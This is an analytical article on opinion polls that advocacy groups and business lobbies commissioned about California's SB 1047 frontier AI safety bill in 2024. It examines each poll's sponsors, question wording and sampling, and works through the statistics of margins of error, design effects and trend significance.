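# Advocacy-commissioned opinion polls on frontier AI safety bills

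## The bills, the groups that paid for polls, and how such a poll is made

A frontier AI safety bill places safety duties on the companies that develop the most powerful and costly artificial intelligence models, to prevent catastrophes such as an AI-assisted biological attack. Legislators in California and other American states have proposed such bills since 2024. Groups that support or oppose the bills have paid for opinion polls about them, called advocacy-commissioned polls, and used the results to tell lawmakers what voters want.

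The best-known case is California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) of 2024. Support for the bill ranged from 28% to about 80%, depending on the poll. Both houses of the Legislature passed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. It remains to be determined whether the polls measured what Californians thought and whether they changed how any legislator or the governor acted. These questions are easily confused, but a poll's accuracy doesn't determine its influence.

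### What SB 1047 would have done

Very few companies would have had duties under the bill. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a computing cost above $100 million. Fine-tuning an existing model (training it further on new data) could also produce a covered model, but only if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

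The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which it defined as mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, the same scale of damage from a model acting with little human oversight, or other harms of comparable gravity. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, make sure it could be shut down completely, write a safety and security protocol, and publish a redacted copy. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have released it. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year, and developers would have had 72 hours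 to report a safety incident.

The bill would have let the state's Attorney General sue violators. The largest fines would have been 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a model right at the threshold. These fines would have applied only if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved updates to the computing thresholds.

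In California, the legislator who carries a bill is its author, and the outside groups that promote it are its sponsors. Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco was the author of SB 1047. The June 2024 analysis *SB 1047*, by staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and the youth-led group Encode Justice. Its list of opponents includes the California Chamber of Commerce and the technology trade groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI also fought the bill, while Anthropic gave it measured support after winning some changes. Among AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton supported the bill and Fei-Fei Li opposed it. Voters who usually take cues from party leaders would not have got a clear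 one, since a Democrat wrote the bill and Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic Speaker of the US House, criticised it.

The tracking page FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* and the legislative documents give this path, all in 2024:

- **February 7:** Wiener introduces the bill.
- **May 21:** The Senate passes it, 32–1.
- **August 15:** Wiener announces substantial amendments.
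- **August 28:** The Assembly passes the amended bill, 48–16.
- **August 29:** The Senate votes again, because the text has changed, and concurs by 30–9 (some accounts give 29–9).
- **September 29:** Newsom vetoes it.

Polls from before and after the August amendments covered different versions of the bill. The successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 1047* show that lawmakers removed both a requirement that developers certify compliance under penalty of perjury and a planned state agency, the Frontier Model Division. They also moved the start of compulsory audits from 2028 to 2026 and replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" as the standard developers had to meet. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) called the narrowing of enforcement the most significant change and described it as ending the Attorney General's power to sue before harm was imminent.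 That goes a little further than the enrolled text, which reserves the large fines for cases where harm has occurred or is imminent but still lists injunctions among the remedies for a violation.

Brookings also listed incorrect claims by the bill's opponents, including that it would apply to small startups and that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. A poll question had to summarize the whole bill in a few sentences, and by the summer supporters and opponents each had their own well-practiced short summaries.

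### Who paid for the polls

The most active commissioner of these polls was the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that Daniel Colson founded to press for regulation of catastrophic AI risks. AIPI is unusually open about the purpose of its polls. In *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, its press release for a September 2024 survey, the group says its mission is to channel how Americans feel about AI to "pressure lawmakers to take action". It says that the field needs an organisation to "both gauge and shape public opinion", and that it will use polling to establish itself with lawmakers as an expert on AI policy. It also concedes that AI is less salient than other political issues, meaning that it matters less to voters when they judge politicians.

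AIPI chose the questions and hoped for a particular result, but that doesn't make its numbers wrong.

Part of the AI Policy Institute's (AIPI) money comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and long-standing donor to work on AI risk, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. *General support of The AI Policy Institute*, an entry in Longterm Wiki's grants database, lists $142,000 from Tallinn in 2024, the year of SB 1047. In the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), its evaluators recommended $1,635,000 for AIPI. AIPI's appeal for donations puts the fund's support over twelve months at about $2.3 million, but the two grants it itemises add up to the fund's lower figure. The appeal sets a base budget of $3.87 million for 2026, with roughly a quarter going to polling, research and events together. AIPI spent $1.12 million in 2025.

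The 2025 round also included $772,000 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and $516,000 for Encode, formerly Encode Justice. The leading pollster on SB 1047 and two of the bill's three sponsors have therefore since received money from the same donor. These grants came after the veto, so they are not evidence of who paid for any survey in 2024.

Three other organisations put out polls on the bill:

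- The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks.
- Economic Security Project Action is an advocacy group better known for campaigning for guaranteed income, and its California branch co-sponsored the bill.
- The California Chamber of Commerce, the state's main business lobby, promoted an August 2024 survey by the firm Bold Decision, known here as the Chamber poll. It was the one that showed most voters unpersuaded.

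### How a commissioned poll comes about

A client may commission a poll to get private advice on which arguments work, a number to publish, or both. For the advice, it orders a message test, a real survey that tries out claims for and against a measure to learn which ones sway people. Many of the problems with these polls arise when one questionnaire serves both purposes.

Critics of a slanted survey often call it a "push poll", but pollsters use the term for something else. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the main US professional body for pollsters, defines a push poll as political telemarketing in disguise. The callers pose as researchers but aim to persuade large numbers of voters, not to measure opinion. AAPOR (2022) lists several signs: callers ask only one or a few questions, all about a single candidate or issue and all strongly negative or all strongly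 positive; they name no organisation or a phony one; and they contact many thousands of people. The Insights Association, a trade body for market researchers, adds that such a call usually lasts 30 to 60 seconds. A message test normally asks more than a few questions, covers both sides or several candidates, collects details such as age and education, and stops at somewhere between 400 and 1,500 interviews. Roll Call (2017) quoted the Democratic pollster Mark Mellman as saying the profession had long agreed on what a push poll is. Professional associations began condemning the practice in the mid-1990s.

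By that definition, a survey of about a thousand Californians on SB 1047 is not a push poll, however loaded its wording, but this only clears the client of fraud. AAPOR holds message tests to the same ethical standard as any other survey, including on false or misleading statements. The Insights Association accepts that serious polls can include "push" questions with explosive or even incorrect content.

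The next step is to write the questionnaire. Few people follow state technology bills, so the pollster has to describe the measure before asking for a view, and the client usually has a say in the description. To try to address this after criticism of its earlier polls, AIPI wrote the questions for its September 2024 survey with Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center and a sceptic of SB 1047. The survey opened with a balanced question, one that gives arguments from both sides before asking for a view. However, its description of the bill referred only to "large AI models" and left out the $100 million threshold. Even a description agreed on by opposing sides can omit something a third person would think essential.

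To find respondents, a pollster can draw names from the voter file, the state's list of registered voters and the elections each has voted in, and contact them by phone, text or email. A cheaper and faster way is to use an online panel, a pool of people who have signed up to take surveys, usually for small rewards. AIPI used web panels for the joint poll, which surveyed 1,018 likely voters, in English only, on September 13 and 14. Likely voters are people the pollster expects to vote, based on their stated intentions or their voting record. Politicians have an obvious reason to care about this group, but the results don't represent all adults.

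Panel members are volunteers, and some kinds of people volunteer more than others. Pollsters usually correct for this by weighting. Suppose college graduates make up half of the respondents but only 40% of the electorate. The pollster then counts each graduate as 0.8 of a person and everybody else as 1.2, so that the weighted sample matches the electorate. AIPI weighted the joint poll by education, gender, race, past vote and a measure of engagement with the survey. Weighting works for traits the pollster knows about, but the results remain biased if people who join panels are also unusually interested in technology, or unusually worried by it, and no weight captures that.

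The weighted percentages have a margin of error, the range that chance in drawing the sample would produce 19 times out of 20. For a simple random sample of *n* people, the margin on a percentage *p* is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is largest when *p* is 50%. For 1,018 people that gives ±3.1 points, but AIPI reported ±3.5. The difference implies that weighting and sampling made the survey's variance about 1.3 times that of a simple random sample, a factor called the design effect. The 1,018 answers were therefore about as precise as 780 from a simple random sample. For a subgroup a quarter the size of the full sample, the margin roughly doubles, to ±7 points.

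Two surveys of this size that ask the same electorate the same question should differ by less than about five points nearly every time. The published figures for SB 1047 were about fifty points apart, a gap that sampling chance cannot explain. The margin of error does not cover other factors that could produce such a gap, such as how the question describes the bill, which people the panel attracts, or whether respondents had any opinion before being asked.

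The client receives toplines, the overall percentages for each answer to each question, and crosstabs, which break the answers down by party, age and so on. A press release then presents the results under a headline. For the joint poll, AIPI drew the headline "2.5x More Voters" from the first question, on which 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it. Other questions in the same survey produced narrower leads, which AIPI reported further down in the release. AIPI says in its appeal to donors that it also takes its polling directly to senior policymakers in both parties.

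The client also decides whether to publish the results. It can keep a disappointing poll private or release only the favorable parts of a mixed one. Message tests lend themselves to selective release because their later questions measure what people say after hearing the client's best arguments, which may be quite different from what they would have said before. The Monmouth University Polling Institute's *Adventures in Campaign Message Polling, part 2* (2010) describes a campaign memo that presented message-test results to the public out of context. AIPI linked to the full toplines and crosstabs of the joint poll, so anyone could check the wording and find the less favorable results. Publishing a survey in full guards against cherry-picking within it, but does not show outsiders how many other surveys the client paid for and kept private.

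## Polls paid for by supporters of SB 1047

Besides the joint poll, supporters of SB 1047 published six polls between May and September 2024 that found majority support for the bill. The Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm co-sponsored the bill, paid for the first. David Binder Research ran that poll and reported the results in *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), a short memo that does not name the client. The AI Policy Institute then polled Californians once in July and twice in August. It published the full July results as *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) and announced the early August results in a press release, *Poll*.

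Two more polls came out in September. Economic Security Project Action, whose California branch co-sponsored the bill, paid for a national survey, and the results are in YouGov's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024). The Latino Community Foundation, a California charity that backed the bill but doesn't specialise in AI, asked about the bill in a broad pre-election survey. Its announcement, *On the Heels of the Harris-Trump Presidential Debate* (2024), deals mostly with the presidential race and ballot measures.

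| Client and pollster | Dates (2024) | Sample, mode and reported margin | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety; David Binder Research | May 18–22 | 800 likely California voters; phone, email and text; English and Spanish; ±3.5 | Describes the safety duties, with no opposing arguments | 77% support; 82% after more description |
| AI Policy Institute | July 9 | 1,000 Californians; web panels; English; ±5.2 | Describes the bill, then gives both sides' arguments | 59% support, 20% oppose |
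| AI Policy Institute | August 4–5 | 1,000 California voters; online; English; ±4.9 | Support for the bill "as currently written", plus questions on Anthropic's changes | 65% support, 25% oppose |
| AI Policy Institute | Late August | Californians; ±4.2 | Describes the bill in the same words as in July | 70% support |
| Latino Community Foundation; BSP Research | Published in September | 902 Latino California voters; online and phone; English or Spanish; ±3.3 | Question 34 of a general election survey | 75% support |
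| Economic Security Project Action; YouGov | September 11–13 | 1,136 registered voters nationwide; online; ±3.1 | Nearly the same text as the May poll | 78% support, 12% oppose; 80% want Newsom to sign |

The lowest figure comes from a question that included the opponents' arguments, and the highest figures come from a description that didn't.

### The description the sponsors used

David Binder Research selected people from the voter file based on their voting history and kept those who seemed likely to vote in November. Its published question describes a proposal to make California companies "developing the next generation of most powerful AI systems" test them for safety risks before release, but doesn't name SB 1047. If the tests showed that a system could cause catastrophic harm, such as shutting down the power grid or creating biological weapons, the company would have to add "reasonable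 safeguards". The Attorney General could hold companies accountable for failing to test their systems or add the safeguards. Of those polled, 77% supported the proposal, including 55% who supported it strongly. Support was 82% among Democrats and 73% among both independents and Republicans.

The description fairly summarizes the bill's main duties, but it omits the audits, the fines, the new state agency that the bill still contained in May, and any opposing arguments. It also omits the $100 million threshold, which would probably have made the bill more popular. Someone who knows only this description has little reason to object, so the 77% mostly shows that few Californians oppose testing a dangerous technology before companies release it. Politicians might well want to know that, but it doesn't establish what Californians thought of SB 1047 as lawmakers were debating it.

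Support rose five points to 82% after respondents heard more about the core provisions. The same people answered both times, so the increase probably reflects a real reaction to what they heard, but the firm mentions no opposing arguments. The memo's opening summary also slightly overstates the data. It says the "vast majority" of voters consider state action a very high priority, but 61% called AI safety regulation a very important priority. The memo's 86% figure includes people who rated it less important than that. On trust, 66% said they distrusted technology companies to give safety enough attention, and 25% trusted them.

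Four months later, YouGov put nearly the same text to registered voters across the United States. A new opening sentence explained that California's legislature had passed the bill and that it could have national effects because so many AI companies are in the state. The poll found 78% in favor, 12% against, and 10% not sure. Two firms using different methods on different populations came within a point of each other, which is good evidence that the text reliably produces this level of support. The agreement doesn't show whether the text was fair, because both polls used it.

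YouGov next asked whether Newsom should sign or reject the bill, this time without a "not sure" option, and 80% chose signing while 20% chose rejecting. Compared with the previous question, the favorable share grew by two points and the unfavorable share by eight, so most of the undecided seem to have gone against the bill when they had to choose. Economic Security Project Action nevertheless used the 80% figure in the title of *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024), where it called the figure "overwhelming" and said the national results echoed the May poll in California. The results were similar, but a national sample is weak evidence about Californians, who are only a small part of it.

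The 75% figure for Latino voters comes from the same press release. The Latino Community Foundation didn't include it in its own announcement, which instead highlighted that eight in ten Latino voters would be more likely to back a candidate who supports regulating AI to ensure it is "safe, secure, and trustworthy". Few candidates would be likely to oppose that goal. Respondents were more divided about the technology itself. According to *What Do California Latinos Think About AI?*, a Sacramento Bee article republished by Governing, 56% called AI "just a new tool" and 44% called it a bad idea that would cost jobs. They named the cost of living, housing, and jobs and the economy as the top issues facing the country.

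This survey had the least direct connection to the campaign for the bill. The Evelyn and Walter Haas, Jr. Fund and the California Community Foundation funded it, and most of it covered other topics. Its 75% figure for Latino support falls between those of two other polls. David Binder Research found 83% support among Latino voters after the extra description, while Latino respondents in AIPI's July survey, which included the case against the bill, favored it by 60% to 20%.

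### What AIPI's July survey found beyond its headline

In October 2023, before SB 1047 existed, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) and Encode Justice, later one of the bill's sponsors, surveyed 1,105 Californians about AI regulation (AIPI, *Poll Finds Majority of Californians Back Safeguards on AI Usage*, 2023). AIPI's July 2024 survey was the first of its three on the bill and a harder test of public support than the sponsors' polls.

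The main question described SB 1047 as a law that would require companies developing advanced AI to conduct safety tests, and would make them liable if their models caused catastrophic harm and they hadn't taken appropriate precautions. Respondents then read that supporters feared cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that opponents expected the bill to harm innovation, create needless red tape, drive companies out of California and hurt small and open-source developers most. After reading both sides' arguments, 59% supported the bill, 20% opposed it and 22% weren't sure.

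Party differences were much larger than in May. Democrats favored the bill by 71% to 10%, independents by 51% to 24% and Republicans by 44% to 33%. This poll did not find the near-unanimity that David Binder Research had called rare in a polarized climate, but the two samples came from different places, so the comparison can't show what caused the difference.

AIPI went on to ask about the bill in several other ways:

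| July question | For the bill | Against | Not sure | For, as a share of those with a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support or oppose the legislation | 59% | 20% | 22% | 75% |
| Agree most with supporters' or opponents' arguments | 57% | 16% | 27% | 78% |
| State legislators should vote for or against it | 47% | 15% | 38% | 76% |
| Newsom should sign or veto it, if it passes | 52% | 14% | 34% | 79% |

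Support fell by 12 points, from 59% on the first question to less than half on the one about legislators. Opposition fell as well, and the undecided share rose from 22% to 38%. Among people who gave a view, about three-quarters sided with the bill on every question, but fewer people had an opinion firm enough to turn into an instruction to their representative. Lawmakers could therefore hear different accounts of the bill's support, all accurate, depending on which question was cited.

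AIPI offered no "not sure" option when it asked whether the bill was too aggressive, just right or not aggressive enough. Of the respondents, 60% chose "just right", 25% "not aggressive enough" and 14% "too aggressive". Earlier in the same questionnaire, 38% of respondents hadn't been able to say how their legislators should vote, so many of them can't have had a settled view on whether the bill was strict enough.

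AIPI also asked about specific provisions and found 74% support for safety measures against hazardous capabilities, 73% for an emergency shutdown capability and 70% for liability for catastrophic harm. Less familiar ideas had less support, mainly because more people were unsure. The Frontier Model Division, the proposed state agency, had 53% support and 13% opposition, with 34% undecided. A public cloud computing platform for AI research had 54% support, with 35% undecided.

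Perhaps the most relevant question for politicians was whether supporting the bill would win or lose them votes. 38% of respondents said they would be more likely to vote for a state representative who supported it, 16% said they would be more likely to vote against one, and 47% said it would make no difference. This fits AIPI's admission that AI ranks low among voters' concerns. Because the question came after a dozen others about the bill, the answers probably overstate how much people would remember about it when voting.

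AIPI's press release, *New Poll*, was selective. It reported the 59%, 57% and 52% but left out the 47% and the question about re-election. It gave no Republican figure for the main question and said that support was "even higher" among Democrats and independents, although the independents' 51% was below the overall 59%. It also reported 73% support for making companies test large models, but the figure in the full results was 67%. The 73% seems to come from the shutdown question. These slips matter less because AIPI again linked to the full results.

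The release also emphasized support among tech workers, who favored the bill by 64% to 17%. But in the AI Policy Institute's crosstabs, only 46% of the same tech workers thought their legislators should vote for the bill, while 64% thought Newsom should sign it if it passed. An 18-point gap between such closely related questions makes these answers a poor basis for a claim about what tech workers think.

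Other groups then spread the headline figures. On July 23 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published the survey as *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024). In it, the institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, said the data confirmed how little impact the campaign to discredit the bill had had. A single survey can't confirm that, because measuring the campaign's impact would take at least one earlier survey with the same question, and ideally a comparison between people who had seen the campaign and people who hadn't.

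### The questions about Anthropic's changes

By the start of August, lawmakers were deciding how far to amend the bill. Anthropic had told the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it would support SB 1047 if the Legislature made certain changes. It wanted to abolish the planned Frontier Model Division and to remove penalties for violations that neither caused harm nor created an imminent risk to public safety. AIPI's poll of August 4 and 5 tested several of the disputed provisions. After hearing arguments from both sides, respondents preferred the existing bill each time:

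- 69% wanted the state to enforce safety standards before any harm occurred, and 17% wanted companies to be liable only after a catastrophe.
- 69% wanted whistleblower protections to include contractors and any safety concern, and 17% wanted to limit them to direct employees and to violations of the safety and security policy.
- 56% wanted to keep the Frontier Model Division, and 16% wanted to remove it.
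- 55% thought the bill was good policy as it stood, and 23% wanted a less strict version.
- 51% opposed letting companies redact their public safety protocols, and 25% would have allowed it.

Of the six polls, this one came closest to asking about a decision that lawmakers had yet to make. Daniel Colson, AIPI's director, overstated the result when he called it an "undeniable public mandate" for the unamended bill. The July survey had found that a third of Californians could not say whether they wanted a Frontier Model Division at all, and few of them had probably studied the matter by early August. In this poll, 28% still took neither side on the Division.

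As AIPI summarised it, the liability question also simplified Anthropic's position. Anthropic would have kept penalties for violations that created an imminent risk, even before a catastrophe. Some of the 69% might have accepted a rule that let the state act on imminent danger. Still, the poll shows that voters who hear both sides tend to prefer prevention to liability after the fact, and that AIPI's opponents could not easily have claimed public demand for the narrower bill. Wiener's amendments of August 15 nevertheless adopted several of Anthropic's changes.

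### What a margin of ±5.2 points implies

AIPI reported a margin of error of ±5.2 points for its July survey, making it less precise than a simple random sample of 1,000 people, which would have a margin of ±3.1 points.

Setting the standard margin formula equal to 0.052, with *p* at 50%, and solving for *n* gives the effective sample size, the size of a simple random sample that would have been equally precise:

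*n* = 0.25 × (1.96/0.052)² ≈ 355

The design effect is therefore 1,000/355, or about 2.8.

Such a loss usually comes from uneven weights. The design effect is approximately 1 + CV², where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their average. YouGov reported that the weights in the September poll had an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.37, which gives a design effect of about 1.14. The poll's 1,136 respondents were therefore about as informative as an unweighted random sample of 1,000. If weighting alone produced AIPI's design effect of 2.8, the standard deviation of its weights was about 1.35 times their average, so a few respondents must have counted for a great deal and many others for very little.

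The heavy weighting suggests that AIPI's raw sample differed a lot from the electorate on the traits used in weighting. Heavy weighting doesn't make a result wrong, because it can remove the bias in such a sample, though it also makes estimates less precise.

Margins of error are much larger for subgroups. If Republicans made up a quarter of the July sample, their effective sample size would be about 89, with a margin of roughly ±10 points on each percentage and ±18 points on the gap between support and opposition. Their 44% to 33% split would then be consistent with either a clear majority for the bill among Republicans with a view or more Republicans opposing it than supporting it. If one respondent in ten worked in tech, the margin on the tech workers' 64% would be about ±16 points.

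Comparing the published margins may also mislead readers about which polls were more precise. David Binder Research's ±3.5 points for 800 people and the Latino Community Foundation's ±3.3 for 902 are what the formula gives for a simple random sample, so neither includes any loss of precision from weighting. AIPI's margin looks worse partly because it accounts for that loss.

### Whether support rose over the summer

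AIPI's three polls found support for SB 1047 at 59%, then 65%, then 70%. Journalist Garrison Lovely wrote in The Guardian in October 2024 that six statewide polls had shown strong majorities for the bill "which rose over time", and he acknowledged that groups sympathetic to the bill had commissioned or conducted them. A real rise in support would be striking, because companies and investors were campaigning against the bill at the time.

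A first check is whether sampling error could explain the increase. Dividing each poll's reported margin of error by 1.96 gives its standard error, the typical size of a chance error. These are 2.65 points for July, 2.50 for early August and 2.14 for late August. The standard error of the difference between two independent polls is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. Dividing the observed difference by that figure gives a *z* score, and statisticians conventionally treat a score above 1.96 as more than chance.

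For the first step, from 59% to 65%, the calculation is:

*z* = 6/√(2.65² + 2.50²) = 6/3.65 ≈ 1.6

For the whole rise, from 59% to 70%, it is:

*z* = 11/√(2.65² + 2.14²) = 11/3.41 ≈ 3.2

The first increase could easily be noise. The second, from 65% to 70%, could also be noise when considered alone (*z* ≈ 1.5). An 11-point rise over the whole period would happen by chance only about once in 800 pairs of polls, so something changed between July and late August. That calculation assumes that AIPI measured the same thing in the same way each time, so the change may have been in the polling rather than in public opinion.

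AIPI kept part of its method constant, describing the bill in the same words and offering the same three answers in July and late August. The August amendments made the bill milder between the two polls, but few respondents would have known this, so it is unlikely to explain much of the rise.

The samples are a more serious problem. AIPI's margin of error fell from ±5.2 to ±4.9 on samples of the same size, so the design effect fell from about 2.8 to 2.5. If the late August poll also had about 1,000 respondents, its margin of ±4.2 implies a design effect of about 1.8. By the joint poll in September, the design effect was 1.3 and AIPI was describing its respondents as "likely" voters. The design effect should stay roughly the same if a pollster recruits and weights people the same way each time, so a fall this large suggests that AIPI changed how it recruited or weighted respondents.

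Between July and early August, the share of respondents who were unsure about the bill fell from 22% to about 10%. Support rose by six points and opposition by five, so the bill's lead went from 39 points to 40. Among people with a view, support fell from 75% to 72%. Over the same four weeks, support for four individual provisions rose by nine or ten points each, including emergency shutdown (from 73% to 82%) and liability (from 70% to 80%). Each increase is about three standard errors, larger relative to sampling error than the change on the bill itself.

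It's hard to see why so many Californians would have started to support emergency shutdown switches in a month when the news was mostly about companies attacking the bill. A sample with more opinionated people, or a questionnaire that made "not sure" less convenient to choose, would produce this pattern by raising support for almost anything AIPI asked about, without anyone changing their mind. Some real growth in support is still possible, since press coverage increased over the summer and undecided people may have started to form views. The three polls can't separate this growth from the effect of the change in method.

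The upward trend also disappears when the other surveys are included. Support was 77% in the May poll, well above any later AIPI result, and 62% in the joint September poll. *August 2024 California Statewide Survey* (2024), the Chamber poll conducted between AIPI's two August surveys, put support at 28%. Opinion on a little-known bill can shift, but it doesn't fall from 65% to 28% and then rise to 70% within a month.

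## How far question wording made the result

AIPI and the firm Bold Decision polled Californians on SB 1047 within days of each other in August 2024 and got opposite results. AIPI's respondents favored the bill by 65% to 25%, while Bold Decision's, interviewed between August 9 and 12 for the Chamber poll, opposed it by 46% to 28%. Neither chance nor a change in public opinion over a few days can explain a gap that large.

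The bill's opponents gained some support around then. Fei-Fei Li criticised it in Fortune on August 6, and Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from San Jose, wrote to Wiener opposing it on August 7, but few voters would have read either piece. Each pollster surveyed about a thousand voters online, and although the samples no doubt differed somewhat, the questions differed far more.

### The Chamber poll's question, clause by clause

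The wording comes from *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024), a memo by Adam Rosenblatt, a partner at Bold Decision. He addressed it to "interested parties" and named no client. The memo includes five questions, the first two about AI in general. Of the 1,005 likely voters surveyed, 87% had recently heard "a lot" or "some" about AI, and 33% viewed it positively while 26% viewed it negatively. None of these five questions asked whether people had heard of SB 1047.

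Before asking how important it was for California to lead the AI industry, Bold Decision told respondents that experts expected AI to bring the state $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs within five years. The jobs figure is hard to take seriously, since California had only about 18 million payroll jobs. CalChamber's own *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy/Industry, Study Concludes* (2024), a press release from later that August, reported 111,259 workers in one AI-related sector in 2023, about a hundredth of the poll's figure. Unsurprisingly, 80% of respondents thought it very or somewhat important for California to lead.

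The question on SB 1047 came next in the memo. If respondents saw the questions in the same order, they had just read about an enormous jobs boom when they learned of a bill that might drive jobs away. The question's description of the bill should be judged against the July 3 version, which was the current text while Bold Decision was interviewing.

Respondents first read that the bill would set up a new state agency "to determine how AI models can be developed". The bill would have created an agency, but this wording exaggerates its power. The July 3 text set up a Frontier Model Division under a five-member Board of Frontier Models. The Division would have reviewed developers' annual certifications, published anonymised reports of safety incidents, charged fees, advised the Attorney General on possible violations, and issued regulations updating which models the law covered. The bill itself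 set developers' duties, and developers only had to "consider" the Division's guidance on how to develop a model safely.

The next clause is much less accurate. It warned that "small startup companies" might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they didn't implement "orders from state bureaucrats", but a startup that could face such fines wouldn't be small. The bill covered new models only above the $100 million threshold, and it capped a first fine at 10% of the computing cost, so a first fine of $20 million would have required a model that cost at least $200 million to train.

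The Chamber had a better argument about fine-tuning. The July text also covered models that a company made by using at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model, and it set no minimum cost. That much fine-tuning costs about $30 million if 10^26 operations cost $100 million. But computing gets cheaper, so the rule could eventually have reached companies with much less money. Lawmakers evidently thought the problem worth fixing, because the August amendments added a $10 million floor. The poll question presented this concern about future years as the bill's main effect.

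The July text doesn't include the "orders from state bureaucrats." The Attorney General would have had to sue, and a court would have imposed the fine for breaking duties set by the statute.

The last clause reported that "some say" burdensome regulations like SB 1047 could lead companies to leave the state or the country and take investment and jobs with them. Opponents did argue this, and a pollster may fairly report it, but the evidence was thin. CalChamber cited an analysis by the consultancy Encina Advisors that concluded substantial parts of the state's AI industry would close or leave. But the figures in the release, such as $24 billion in annual wages in one sector, describe the industry's size and don't estimate how much of it would be lost. Moving away also wouldn't have freed a company from the bill, which applied to anyone doing business in California.

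The question included no reason for the bill. It didn't use the words "safety", "risk" or "harm", or mention the cyberattacks and biological weapons that the bill was meant to prevent. Respondents read about an agency, fines and departing companies, and then had to answer "given everything you just read". It's a little surprising that 28% still supported the bill after reading this.

### The reaction, and the Chamber's defense

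The Chamber got the result into Politico's California newsletter just before the final floor votes in late August, without publishing the full results. Garrison Lovely obtained the question wording and reported it in The American Prospect, and the Chamber added the full results later the same day.

Wiener told Lovely that the poll described "a made-up bill no one is authoring" and called the item a push poll question. It wasn't a push poll by AAPOR's definition, since Bold Decision interviewed an ordinary sample and tabulated the answers. But Wiener's complaint about the content mostly holds up. An unnamed Democratic strategist unconnected to the bill called the question "really badly biased" and was surprised that it produced only 46% opposition. Teri Olle, director of the bill's co-sponsor Economic Security California, also pointed out that the question hadn't produced a majority against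 the bill.

Bold Decision's poll offered "neutral" as a middle answer, and 26% of respondents chose it. Among those who took a side, 62% opposed the bill. The poll cannot show how many of these people would have opposed the bill after reading a fairer description of it, because every respondent read the same one.

Denise Davis, speaking for the Chamber, replied that the question came directly from language in the bill and highlighted its financial penalties. This is partly true of the penalties, since one can calculate a fine in the tens of millions from the bill's percentages. But her reply doesn't explain the question's references to small companies and bureaucrats. The bill's opening findings mention startups, but as one of the groups the state should help get access to computing power.

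The Chamber's own lobbying is a closer source for the wording. CalChamber (2024), reporting on a letter to legislators that April, had complained of a new regulatory body with an "ambiguous and ambitious purview" and fines that could reach "many millions", and had argued that the federal government should handle AI safety. The poll covered all of these points. Rosenblatt then attributed the Chamber's concerns to voters, writing in his summary that they were greatly concerned that laws like SB 1047 would hurt innovation, jobs and the economy. That concern came from the question's wording, and none of the five published questions asked whether voters shared it.

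Some of the rebuttals to the Chamber relied on a later version of the bill. The American Prospect explained that the Attorney General could sue if a model had caused harm or imminently threatened public safety. That condition applied to the large fines only after the August amendments. Under the July text, a court could have imposed them for a violation that hurt nobody. But the amendments also weakened the Chamber's position by removing the Frontier Model Division, the agency in its question, before Politico published the poll result. A Board of Frontier Models remained in the bill.

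### The same test for the supporters' questions

The description that David Binder Research used in May and YouGov reused in September was accurate about testing and safeguards, and its phrase "the next generation of most powerful AI systems" gave people a rough idea of which models the bill covered. Nothing in it was as misleading as "small startup companies". But it was as one-sided as the Chamber's question, since it named the dangers and left out the costs and objections.

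Pollsters can describe the same penalties in very different ways. Supporters told respondents that the Attorney General could hold companies "accountable", while the Chamber told them that companies might pay tens of millions of dollars in the same lawsuits. Most people think companies should be accountable but dislike the idea of the state bankrupting a small business, so the choice of wording could affect their answers.

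AIPI did better by presenting both sides. Its July question gave the opponents' case more words than the supporters' (55 to 47) and put it last, where respondents would remember it best. The opponents' case included drawbacks such as red tape and companies leaving California, although it mentioned no fines or job losses.

The weak point in the AI Policy Institute's (AIPI's) wording was the other arguments it gave opponents. It had them accuse the bill's supporters of "fear mongering". Some opponents did talk that way, but the accusation is about the supporters' motives and gives respondents no information about the bill. It came right after a sentence about biological weapons, which may have made the opponents sound glib. AIPI also left out some of their more serious objections, including two from CalChamber that a voter might well find persuasive. CalChamber had argued that the law should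 regulate risky uses of AI instead of the technology itself, and that the person who misuses a model should be liable for the harm, since its developer can't foresee every misuse.

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) used the phrase again in early August, when it asked people which side's arguments they agreed with more. It reported that 70% chose the supporters' warning about dangerous uses and 16% chose the opponents' case, which AIPI summarised as harm to innovation and fear-mongering. Some of that 54-point lead may have come from how AIPI worded the opponents' case.

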